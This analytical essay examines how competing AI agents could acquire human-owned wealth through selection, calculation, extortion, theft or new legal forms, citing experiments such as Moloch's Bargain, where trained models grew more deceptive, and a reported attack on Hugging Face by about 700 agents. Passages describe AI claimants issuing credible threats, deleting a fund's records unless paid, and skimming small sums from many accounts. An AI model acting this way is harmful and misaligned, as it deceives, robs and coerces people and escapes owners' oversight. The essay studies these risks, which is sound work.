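People can control which systems they copy and still get traits they did not want. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Moloch" is some writers' name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The models were explicitly told to be truthful as they wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

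For each product, the model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then retrained the model on the winning pitch and discarded the loser. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing, and the same numbers of candidates and news stories. This is selection on a small scale, because the pitches vary, the customers choose between them, and the model retains what won.

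After training with comments, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against the original model, and Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests and 54.9% of its election contests. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind of harmful content, before and after this training.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
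|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims about products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. Some of the false statements were ordinary, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

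The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger than the table does. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but that was an increase from fewer than two posts in a hundred to about five. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the larger sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

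It is also unclear how far the deception helped the models win. When El and Zou trained Qwen without comments, its misleading product claims rose by 57%, but its sales hardly improved. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that test did not separate honest pitches from dishonest ones. So the experiment is good evidence that dishonesty can increase when people select only for success, but weaker evidence that customers reward dishonesty.

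A customer who pays extra because an agent falsely says a product contains silicone loses money, even though the agent bears him no ill will. That loss is still far smaller than losing everything in his account. The training also contained no penalty for false claims, but a developer could add one by discarding dishonest pitches before retraining. This would be equivalent to removing a tenth of the acquisitive agents, and it would work only as well as the developer could recognise false claims.

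### Buyers and institutions under pressure

Companies that select AI agents also compete, so Alchian's argument applies to them too. If careful checks reduce a company's sales, less careful companies may take its place. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI harder to control. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers gave up this transparency for systems that learn by themselves and perform better.

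How much this matters depends on how much the checks slow a firm's growth. Suppose careful firms grow by 9% a year and careless ones by 10%. If careless firms start with 1% of the market, they will need about 500 years to reach half of it. If careful firms grow by only 5% a year, careless ones will need about 99 years. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that ruthless competition does not necessarily produce dangerous traits. Airlines compete hard on price, for example, but an airline loses passengers after a crash, and regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft model for every airline at once.

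*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process in which institutions drift away from human interests without any AI systems coordinating to seize power. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff. Once AI systems supply the work and most of the tax revenue, a state loses less by neglecting its citizens, and companies that wait for a human manager's approval fall behind those that don't. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for the people who make it.

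The effects can also reinforce one another, since companies with more economic power can influence the laws that are meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from how institutions work and do not measure the drift.

Such a drift could make ownership less valuable to idle owners without changing who owns what. A shareholder with small stakes in 3,000 companies has little reason to watch any one of them, and he would understand AI-run companies even less than today's. If their managers kept reinvesting the profits and never paid a dividend, he would still own his shares but couldn't live on them.

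### Being dispossessed and being outgrown

Selection for agents that acquire more can lead them to dispossess others or to outgrow them, depending on whether it is easier to gain wealth by taking it or by creating it. A council that takes ten of a family's hundred hectares dispossesses the family of those ten. If the family keeps all hundred while factories spring up around the village, the factory owners outgrow the family, which may still grow richer, but more slowly than they do.

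Some people who compare idle human owners to landowners expect them to decline without anyone breaking the law. They point out that owners rarely know exactly what others can earn with their capital. A landlord in 1750 knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent so that his tenant kept very little. He had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner could pay him a good rent and still keep most of the profit. AI agents in new industries could build up their own capital in this way, even if humans owned everything at the start.

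Suppose 1% of the capital that humans hold passes to newcomers in each round of growth. After n rounds humans hold 0.99ⁿ of the total, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. If all capital also grows by 10% a round, human wealth changes by a factor of

(1.10 × 0.99)⁶⁹ ≈ 359

So by the time humans have lost half their share, the economy is about 718 times as large and they are about 359 times as rich. Some descendants of the old landowners are in a similar position: they have far less power than a lord had in 1750, but they get better medical care.

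The result depends heavily on how much wealth newcomers take each round, and whether they take it from growth or from existing capital. If newcomers got 1% of each round's growth and left existing capital alone, humans would need about 760 rounds to lose half their share. If newcomers got half the growth, which proponents think is closer to what happened in past industrial booms, it would take about 15 rounds, and human wealth would only have doubled by then. The calculation also assumes that nothing flows back to humans, that both sides earn the same return, and that nobody uses force. Rounds are shorter when an economy grows faster, because capital changes hands faster.

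The argument also requires that the newcomers work for themselves. If every AI agent worked faithfully for a human owner, the profits from new industries would go to humans too. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that can accumulate wealth on their own account, and a human monopoly on ownership would prevent that accumulation if people could enforce one.

Even without any leak, AI systems could outgrow humans if humans spent more of their income. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied which traders survive in the long run when markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every possible event. They found that in an economy whose size stays within fixed limits, survival depends only on traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. If two traders have equally accurate beliefs, the less patient one's share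 shrinks towards nothing, whatever either trader's appetite for risk.

For one common kind of preference, patience can be measured by the fraction of wealth that someone keeps each year. Suppose human owners keep 95% and AI agents keep 99%, and both earn a return of 10%. Human wealth then grows by 4.5% a year and AI wealth by 8.9%, so the ratio of AI to human wealth doubles about every 17 years. People who live on their returns have to spend some of them, while an AI agent might reinvest almost everything. Blume and Easley also show that their result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. A government that taxed AI capital more heavily than human capital could cancel the advantage.

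Being outgrown can still hurt people who need things that do not become more plentiful, such as land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, each group can buy a share of the land equal to its share of total wealth. After 69 rounds of leakage, humans would have 359 times their old wealth but could bid for only half the land. After 690 rounds, they could bid for about a thousandth. Someone who owned her house and the ground under it would be safe from higher bids as long as she did not have to sell, but a renter could lose his home to agents that legally outbid him.

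## Whether optimization can do what resentment did in revolts

The agent that diverts pension money to buy chips works alone, and a population of acquisitive agents can grow without cooperation. The French peasants who burned manor records in 1789 acted together at serious risk, and courts hanged some of them. Whether AI systems could do anything similar without anger depends on what anger did for the peasants.

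Angry people tend to agree on whom to attack, and they join a revolt even though it would be safer to leave it to their neighbours. Others believe their threats, because angry people will accept a loss to hurt someone who has wronged them. They also have some idea of what would make up for the wrong. Among AI systems, optimization pressure would have to have the same four effects. Optimization pressure is the combined push towards higher scores, profits or goals that comes from training, selection and an agent's own planning.

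### Agreeing on a target

In *Understanding Ethnic Violence* (2002), the political scientist Roger Petersen compared several emotions as explanations of ethnic violence in twentieth-century Eastern Europe. Each emotion would lead people to attack a different group. People moved by hatred attack a group that others have often attacked before on similar grounds. People moved by resentment attack a group that ranks above their own and that they think they can bring down. Rank is visible in who staffs the police and senior civil service, whose language is official and who holds the land. Fear, one of the most widely accepted explanations in political science, explained little in most cases.

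Petersen infers resentment largely from when the violence happens and whom it hits, so his evidence for it is indirect. But a calculating agent would choose its targets differently, going after whoever had the most to take for the least trouble. An owner's rank or idleness would matter only if it made him easier to rob. If a badly guarded company run by AI held more money than a thousand pensioners, the agent would rob the company. Humans would be in danger as a class only if they were easy to rob as a class, for instance because they all used the same banking software.

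Under selection, no agent has to choose its targets well, because agents try many targets and operators copy the agents that bring in money. Shared training could also lead many agents to the same target without communicating, since copies of a model that search for weak accounts will tend to find the same ones.

These substitutes are less persistent than resentment. A calculating thief will move on to another house if the owner installs a better lock, but peasants who resented their lord would have kept resenting him however well he secured the manor.

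### Turning out when it is safer to stay at home

In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson drew wide attention to the problem that people are tempted to let others take the risk. During El Salvador's civil war, which ended in 1992, peasants who gave the guerrillas tortillas and information risked their lives, yet stood to gain no more than neighbours who gave nothing. The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood interviewed both kinds of peasant over many years and concluded in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* that the supporters had acted for moral and emotional reasons.

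Some of them occupied estates even though they could already use abandoned land. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*, they took pride in asserting their interests, which Wood calls "the pleasure of agency". They may flatter themselves when they describe their past courage, and much of their outrage was about state killings rather than the landowners' income. Still, the explanation fits the problem well, because only participants can feel this pleasure.

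Without resentment, agents would need another reason to join a claim. Suppose 10,000 agents could each gain 1,000 euros from a joint claim, the chance of success equals the share of agents that join, and joining costs 50 euros. Each agent that joins raises the chance by 1/10,000, which is worth 10 cents to that agent. If every agent cares only about its own account, none will join. A peasant in the same position would join if the satisfaction of taking part were worth at least 49.90 euros to him.

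A common goal solves the problem without any such satisfaction. If all 10,000 agents want to raise the same total, each counts the 10 cents for all of them, so joining is worth 1,000 euros and costs 50. This requires them to want the same total, not just to have the same kind of goal. Two heirs who each want the whole house have the same kind of goal, but their goals conflict. Copies of one model that manage money for rival firms could conflict in the same way.

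Shared training could also help by making some agents so alike that they always decide the same way. If 5% of the agents are this alike, they raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points when they all join, which is worth 50 euros to each. Above 5%, each does better if they all join. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason like this, since its choice doesn't cause its copies to choose the same. An agent that takes its copies' choices as given would still stay out.

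Agents can use messages to find out who is willing and to divide up the work. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages, so large numbers of agents can act together without a grievance. Those agents seem to have had little to lose by joining, though, so the case doesn't show what they would do if each had more at stake.

Selection is the weakest substitute for resentment, and it may even work against joint action. An agent that stays out of a successful claim earns 1,000 euros, while one that joins earns 950, so an operator who copies the best earners will copy the ones that stayed out. This changes if operators copy whole teams, because a team with enough members willing to join earns more than a team whose members stay out.

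The similarity between AI copies is also a weakness. A developer who finds out why one copy joined a revolt can retrain or switch off all of them, whereas Louis XVI had no such power over the peasants.

### Threats that are costly to carry out

Suppose a claimant threatens to wreck a fund unless it gets a share. If the fund refuses, the claimant gains nothing by wrecking it, so a claimant that cares only about money will not carry out the threat, and a fund that knows this can ignore it. The economist Robert Frank proposed in the 1980s that emotions solve this problem. In the summary given by *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), anger makes people punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it, and cheats who know this leave such people alone.

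Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, put a version of this idea into a game. The first player can leave 13 dollars to the second and keep 7, or she can grab 17 and leave him 3. If she grabs, he can accept the 3 dollars or destroy all the money. His utility is

u = own money − θ · F · other player's money

Here θ measures how strongly he wants to hurt someone who frustrates him. F is his frustration, the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get.

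If he expected 13 dollars, F is 10. Accepting gives him 3 − 170θ and destroying the money gives him 0, so he destroys it if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If θ is 0, he accepts, and the first player, who foresees this, grabs. He also accepts if he expected the grab, whatever θ is, because then F is 0.

In this model, a threat works by changing what both players expect. Once he says he will punish a grab, and both believe it, he expects her to share. A grab would then make him angry enough to punish it. Dufwenberg and colleagues report in their draft that threats in the laboratory deterred grabbing and made punishment more common.

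A calculating AI system could make its threats credible in other ways. Collins points out that calculation can sometimes replace an emotion, since people also behave well when others will find out. An AI claimant that expects to bargain with 500 funds has reason to wreck the first one that refuses, so that the other 499 believe its threats. This works less well for a final claim on everything, because no other funds remain to be convinced. The claimant could also set up a program that deletes a fund's records unless the money arrives. But the threat works only if the fund knows about the program, and then the fund's engineers will look for it.

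Training might also leave a model with a habit of punishing. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four language models watch one player split 30 points with another. Each model could then spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the first player's earnings. The models punished more often than the 1,017 people who played the same game, and the odds that o3-mini would punish were about twelve times the human odds. The models treated a split of 16 to 14 almost as harshly as one of 20 to 10. Having to spend more points to punish discouraged the models less than it discouraged people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to spend more.

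An owner who faced such a model would have reason to take its threats seriously. But the points were worth nothing to the models, each agent was playing a person whose profile the researchers had given it, and the newest model dates from May 2025. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, responded more than the other two to how many points they had to give up. If that trend has continued, later models may be closer to a claimant that acts on calculation rather than resentment.

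Asking the agents about their feelings first also made them punish more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between feeling and punishing was not simply inherited from training text, but the question might have led the models to draw on stories in that text in which upset people punish. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most of the models it tested, like people, rejected more unfair offers after prompts meant to make them sad or disgusted. The paper leans towards explaining this by training text, suggesting that the models' training data included descriptions of the human experiments.

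Frank's theory also requires that anger be hard to fake, because otherwise nobody would believe it. Collins doubts that this is true even of people, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. A language model can write a furious letter for a fraction of a cent, then a cheerful one. An AI claimant's words alone are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and owners would learn more from what it did the last time somebody refused it.

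### What would end the claim

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, describe anger as a way of bargaining for better treatment by threatening to harm others or withhold benefits from them. On this theory, everyone gives other people's welfare some weight relative to their own. Someone who weighs your welfare at half his own will take 1 euro for himself if it costs you 2, but he won't take 4 if it costs you 9. You get angry when his behaviour shows that he gives your welfare less weight than you think you are due.

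*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) found that people in six cultures judged that anger would be stronger when the harm was large, the offender gained little by it, and he knew whom he was harming. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* later replicated the theory's predictions. The theory also explains why a sincere apology usually ends anger even without money. The apology is a sign that the offender will give the other person's interests more weight in future.

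Recognition mattered in El Salvador too. Wood's chapter *The Puzzle of Insurgent Collective Action* opens her book with a member of a land defence committee explaining in 1992 what the war had achieved. He was unsure about higher incomes, but said "that we not be seen as slaves, that we've won".

An apology matters to a calculating agent only if it makes payment more likely. It wouldn't help an owner to prove that she earned her shares through forty years of nursing, because the agent never claimed otherwise. The agent stops when getting the next euro would cost more than that euro is worth to it. If its goal is open-ended and its costs keep falling, it could keep pressing for more after every concession.

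Resentful people can be harder to satisfy than calculating ones. *Anger and political conflict dynamics* notes that angry people will give up money to punish an offender and are more biased in how they process information, so anger can lead both sides to keep escalating a conflict. Calculating opponents can be relied on to stop when fighting no longer benefits them.

### An offer of 10 percent

Suppose a fund owned by idle humans earns 100 million euros a year and offers a claimant 10 million a year in return for peace.

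A calculating claimant would accept a fund's offer of 10 million to stop pressing for more if pressing on would cost 8 million and have a 30% chance of winning 50 million. Pressing on would then be worth only 0.3 × 50 − 8 = 7 million. However, the fund must pay at the end of each year in which the claimant has not pressed on. If it pays in advance, the claimant will keep the 10 million and press on anyway.

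If better tools later cut the claimant's costs to 3 million, pressing its claim will be worth 12 million, more than the fund's offer of 10 million, and the claimant will start again. The fund can then raise its offer above 12 million, or keep it at 10 million and arrange an expected penalty of more than 2 million. Either would make stopping the better choice, although the claimant would earn more from the higher offer. The fund has to recalculate these amounts every year.

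Suppose the claimant's only weapon is to stop the fund's income altogether, which would leave both sides with nothing. If the claimant only calculates, it will accept any offer above zero. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that this is the standard result for a purely rational player in the ultimatum game, where one side proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

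A resentful claimant may refuse a low offer and wreck the fund instead. Under the utility function from *Credible Threats*, with money in millions and θ at 0.01, a claimant that expected half of an income of 100 million would refuse 10 million. That offer leaves it 40 million short and the fund with 90 million, so accepting is worth 10 − 0.01 × 40 × 90 = −26, while wrecking the fund is worth 0. The claimant would accept a minimum of about 22 million. If it had expected only 20 million, accepting 10 million would be worth 1, so it would take the offer.

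Some people refuse unfair offers even when refusing does not harm the other side. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, 30% to 40% of people rejected an unfair offer when only they lost money, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. So even a fund that was impossible to wreck could not be sure of peace with a resentful claimant.

Resistance may also wear off. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language models in the role of ordinary people played ten rounds of the ultimatum game. The average offer fell by about a third. Rejections peaked at 19% in the seventh round but dropped to around 2% by the end. According to the paper, repeated games between people follow a similar course.

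In a population under selection, no one can accept the offer on behalf of the rest. Suppose the fund divides the 10 million equally among all agents with an active claim, and keeping a claim active costs 0.5 million. Operators will deploy more such agents until there are 20, when each agent's share only covers its cost. If the fund doubles its offer to 20 million, it will get 40 claimants, each no better off than before.

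| Claimant | An apology without money | A warning of penalties | The claim goes on while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful | May end the claim | May deter it or make it angrier | It still feels wronged |
| Calculating | Changes nothing | Works if believable and large enough | Pressing on pays better than stopping |
| Population under selection | Changes nothing | Changes nothing until somebody imposes them | Operators keep copying agents that claim |

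A fund could therefore deter a calculating claimant with a penalty it never has to use. To reduce claims from a population under selection, someone has to keep catching agents and making their claims unprofitable. Real AI systems could involve both calculation and selection, since operators may select among agents that also calculate.

### Complaints that spread because they pay

Grievance-like behaviour could also spread through selection. Suppose thousands of agents negotiate with human-owned funds over fees for their operators, and those that complain of unfair treatment get 12 million while the polite ones get 10 million. Operators renew the complaining agents, and after a few years most agents complain. The agents don't have to plan this or feel anything, and the operators may not know why the complaining agents do better.

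People give more to those who seem angry. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* found that participants in a version of the ultimatum game made more fair offers to angry opponents than to happy ones. People may be less generous to a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that people do not see a machine as enforcing a norm when it rejects an offer, because they think of enforcing norms as something moral agents do. It therefore predicts that people will find it less appropriate for a model to reject a human's offer than for a person to do so.

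A complaint also needs power behind it. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* notes that anger from someone who can't make the other side worse off may change nothing or bring retaliation. An agent that runs a fund's accounts can hurt the fund by stopping work, while one that only writes to the fund cannot. If every agent learns to complain, funds will learn to ignore complaints, which should make complaining less profitable again.

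Also, agents willing to take costly revenge might not survive. The model in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) has two possible long-run outcomes. Either vengeful and non-vengeful types coexist and both gain from it, or only the non-vengeful type survives.

If Frank and Sell are right, human anger spread in much the same way, because it brought our ancestors better treatment. We don't conclude from this that people only pretend to be angry. Likewise, the fact that selection produced an agent's complaints doesn't show that they are pretense. It makes more sense to judge them by how they respond to events.

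A fund could announce that it will no longer pay out in response to complaints, and keep to it. Calculating agents would stop complaining as soon as they believed the announcement, while resentful ones might complain more. If selection had produced a fixed habit of complaining, each agent would carry on, and complaints would become rarer only as operators replaced the agents.

An apology without money would help to distinguish agents that complain out of habit from agents with a state that works like anger. It should quiet an agent that has such a state but make no difference to one that complains by rote. The fund could also check whether agents keep complaining in private notes that they have no reason to think anyone will read, which a calculating agent would not do. If the complaints continued in private and stopped after an apology, the agents would have something that worked much like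 resentment, and the fund's payments would have helped it spread.

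## How an AI system could press a claim without owning property

The agents that complained to the funds were negotiating for their operators, who would have received the money. To own money, sign a contract or sue in its own name, an AI system would have to be a legal person, with its own legal rights and duties. Humans, companies and cities are all legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. An AI system could still come to control human wealth that it had no legal right to own.

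### What the law rules out

Legal persons do not have to be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) says that the dominant theory treats anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person, and that ships already qualify. A legislature could therefore make AI systems legal persons, though a few US states have passed laws denying them that status.

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny legal personhood to AI. The bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves it for companies.

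The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and lawmakers to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The law defines personhood to include the rights of persons "other than an individual", so a Utah court could not give an AI system the more limited status of a company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

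AI Frontiers counts four states with bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. But Liebman points out that North Dakota's lawmakers removed the ban from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Tennessee's 2026 law also looks more like a definition. *HB 849* (2025), from the bill tracker FastDemocracy, summarises the law as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

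Oklahoma's House passed a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would go further than the laws in force. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, and from serving as a director or manager of a company. Assets that an AI system generates or manages would belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Read literally, this could give a pension fund's assets to the firm that runs the fund's AI, though the sponsor presumably did not intend that.

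The laws in force have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no such rights to lose. They also leave open whether an AI system may run a company that is itself a legal person, according to AI Frontiers.

### Keeping the shares and giving up control

Suppose Marta inherits all the shares in a company that owns warehouses worth a million euros. The company earns 10% a year, and an AI system operated by her bank decides what to do with the income. It pays Marta 2% of the company's value each year and reinvests the rest. In the first year she gets 20,000 euros, and the system directs the other 80,000.

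Owners have good reasons to give managers this much freedom. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) gives the example of a manager who is ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price and so can't save the company money when the market price falls.

Marta has transferred control of the company but still owns it. The 80,000 euros belong to her company, and so does whatever the system buys with them. She can demand a larger payout, hire another manager, sell the shares or leave them to her daughter, and a court would back her. Anyone who bought the company would have the same rights, so it should still sell for about a million euros.

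It would sell for less if nobody could overrule the system, perhaps because every manager on the market ran on the same model. The shares would then be worth only what their future payouts are worth. If buyers want a yearly return r, and payouts start at D and grow at a rate g, a standard formula gives the value of the shares as

V = D/(r − g)

Here D is 20,000 euros and r is 10%. If the system always pays out a fifth of the income, g depends on what the company earns on the money it reinvests.

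| Return on reinvested money | Growth of payouts per year | Payout after ten years (euros) | Value of the shares today (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 43,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 4% | 29,600 | 333,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

If the reinvested money earns 10%, Marta loses nothing by waiting for it. If it earns her nothing, for instance because the system spends it on computing time for a goal of its own, the shares lose four fifths of their value even though she still holds all of them. She might not notice for some years, because the first payout is the same in all three cases.

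The bank's fee is easier to see, since it appears on her statement. An annual fee of 1% of the assets would leave her with about 26% less after thirty years than with no fee. The fee goes to the bank because the AI system can't own it.

None of this requires anyone to resent Marta. A bank that charges a percentage of assets earns more when its clients' companies keep their income instead of paying it out, so it may renew the AI systems that pay out least.

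### Owners in name only

Delaware was the legal home of 68% of the 500 largest US companies in 2022. It currently requires corporate directors to be human. A director may follow an AI system's advice on everything but still has to sign the decisions. In the summer of 2026, the state announced draft legislation for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that would need no directors, managers or employees. State lawmakers are expected to take it up in January 2027.

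The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes how such a company would work. A single "member", roughly a shareholder, would put in the capital, and an AI agent would run the company on its own. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would have to tell business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. The plan is an experiment. Most individual tests would be limited to 24 months, and the law would expire after three years unless lawmakers extended it.

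The member would own the company and the agent would control it, as in Marta's case. The agent would have to keep a log, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, so a member who read it could see where the money went. But the member may itself be a company, and someone whose holding company owned 300 of these businesses would be unlikely to read all 300 logs.

He would also have less reason to watch than an ordinary business owner, because he would not be liable for a company's debts unless he had underfunded it or used it to commit fraud or break the law. Delaware's Secretary of State told reporters that the law is meant to define who is liable, but some legal scholars fear it would help people avoid liability.

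Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a related problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many, each with very little capital. A customer with a large claim against one of them could then collect almost nothing. In that case, the AI system is only a means of moving wealth from customers to the human owner.

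A business could even lose its owner. Fagan imagines a newsletter that software compiles, sends out and bills for. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the software could go on collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers, with no owner to notice. If the newsletter also escaped tax, it could undercut newsletters that have owners.

Fagan wants the law to give such a system to a new owner. If it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, the new owner would generally be the first person to gain access to it and take custody. The state or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing a system that was not otherwise worth the trouble. The system's wealth would then return to human ownership, though not necessarily to the person who started the system.

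### A-corps and wages for AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a permanent legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and it would hold property and pay damages in its own name.

The A-corp proposal is meant to solve the problem of identifying AI agents. If an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up your internet connection, and one of them breaks into a neighbour's network, it isn't obvious whom to punish or even how many agents there are. An A-corp would be a company with a secure digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the company's without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AI systems. Courts could then trace each action to a company and fine it.

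The fines are supposed to work because, as Bostrom argued, resources help with almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard the company's assets and share control only with AI systems that want the same things. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would generally have the same goals as their top managers.

If the owner withdraws all the profits every month, the fines will hardly deter the managers, because they have little to lose. The fines work better when he leaves the money in, but then his wealth serves the managers' goals. The design therefore seems to need owners who hold the title but seldom use it. A public registry and the certificates would at least let an attentive owner see what the company had done. The design assumes only that the managers have goals, not that they feel resentment.

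An A-corp would also give AI systems a way to receive wages. Today a customer who pays for an agent's translation pays the operator. If an A-corp earned 200 euros for the translation and spent 150 on computing, its managers could save the remaining 50 or spend it on more computing. The customer would get a translation at a known price.

Wages alone might transfer little wealth to AI systems, though. AI systems are cheap to copy, so competition for the same work could push wages down to roughly the cost of running one more copy. An A-corp would build up savings only if it had something its rivals could not easily copy, or if the law set a minimum wage.

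### Humans who campaign for AI

AI systems could also gain entitlements if people demanded them. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood to eventually win political recognition, partly because lawyers can argue by analogy with the rights of companies. Some people already care a great deal about particular AI systems. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, many users protested, including some who had called their AI companion a husband.

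*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) considers marriage to an AI companion. In its fictional example, Brad, a rich and lonely novelist who stopped speaking to his brother long ago, buys a companion from a company named Dotori and depends on it for decades. Marriage brings joint property and the right to inherit without a will, so if Brad married the companion, his fortune could go to it.

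Cheong assumes that the company, Dotori, can still alter the companion or switch it off. That power would effectively give Dotori control of any fortune the companion inherited. Cheong opposes such marriages, partly because companies could exploit the attachment, and prefers narrower protections for people in these relationships. Missouri lawmakers have considered a House bill, *HB 1769*, which provides that no AI system can be a spouse.

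Copying makes any entitlement hard to limit. If a state granted every running AI system ten euros a month for its upkeep, a company that started a million copies would collect ten million euros a month. AI Frontiers raises a similar concern about votes. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any right for AI would lead to others until humans were disempowered, and they count Delaware's plan as a step in that direction. They want natural persons to keep control of AI systems. Their argument is a political forecast, and a legislature could grant a small entitlement and stop there.

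Human owners would notice a campaign of this kind, since they would read about it and later pay the taxes. The campaigners might be indignant about how people treat AI systems, but the AI systems would not have to resent anyone.

### People with grievances of their own

Resentment matters most where humans without capital use AI against humans who have it. Suppose a landlord has overcharged 200,000 tenants by 150 euros each. A lawyer would charge each of them 600 euros, so none of them sues, however angry they are. If an AI agent can prepare and file each claim for five euros, the tenants can recover 30 million euros at a total cost of one million.

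The anger is the tenants', and they receive the money. The agents contribute the work and organisation that McCarthy and Zald emphasised. If AI makes both easy to obtain, people may act on many grievances that would previously have led to no action. Landlords could use the same agents to contest the claims.

Voters without shares could make a much larger claim by electing a government that taxes capital heavily and puts the proceeds in a public fund. The state would formally own the wealth, but if the government gave an AI system the job of managing the fund, the citizens would be in Marta's position. They would have won the shares from the rich but left the decisions about reinvestment to a machine that took no side in the dispute.

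### Theft

Theft needs no change in the law and no cooperation from the owner. According to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. That averages about $40,000 per complaint. The concern behind these figures is human criminals who use AI as a tool and keep what they steal. The Kentucky lawmaker is preparing a bill for 2027 to stop them from blaming the AI.

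An AI system that stole for itself would need somewhere to keep the money. It could pay a person to open a bank account, or use a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the key can use. A single victim would notice the loss of 40,000 dollars at once, but the system could get the same amount by taking four cents from each of a million accounts, and few of those victims would check. None of this requires resentment, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

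An AI system that stole property would also control it without owning it, since theft does not generally transfer ownership. But Marta chose her manager and can dismiss it, while a victim of theft would first have to find out who has the key.

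## Whether AI systems would respect human property for their own sake

Several writers hope that AI systems' self-interest would protect people who live on what they own. In their view, AI systems would need secure property to deal with one another, and they couldn't rob humans without making their own property less secure. Even an AI system that kept stolen money in a wallet would benefit if other thieves were caught, since one of them might find the wallet's key. If these writers are right, humans could stay rich without being useful, liked or well defended.

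### Why nobody robs the retired

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots with no values of their own. Experts he met at a workshop around the same time wanted capable robots with the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that both groups had missed the main point. Someone choosing a country to retire in looks for people he knows, low prices and little risk of being robbed, rather than studying how its inhabitants answered a survey about values.

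In a world of robots far more capable than people, humans would have few skills to sell. They could still live comfortably on their wealth if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

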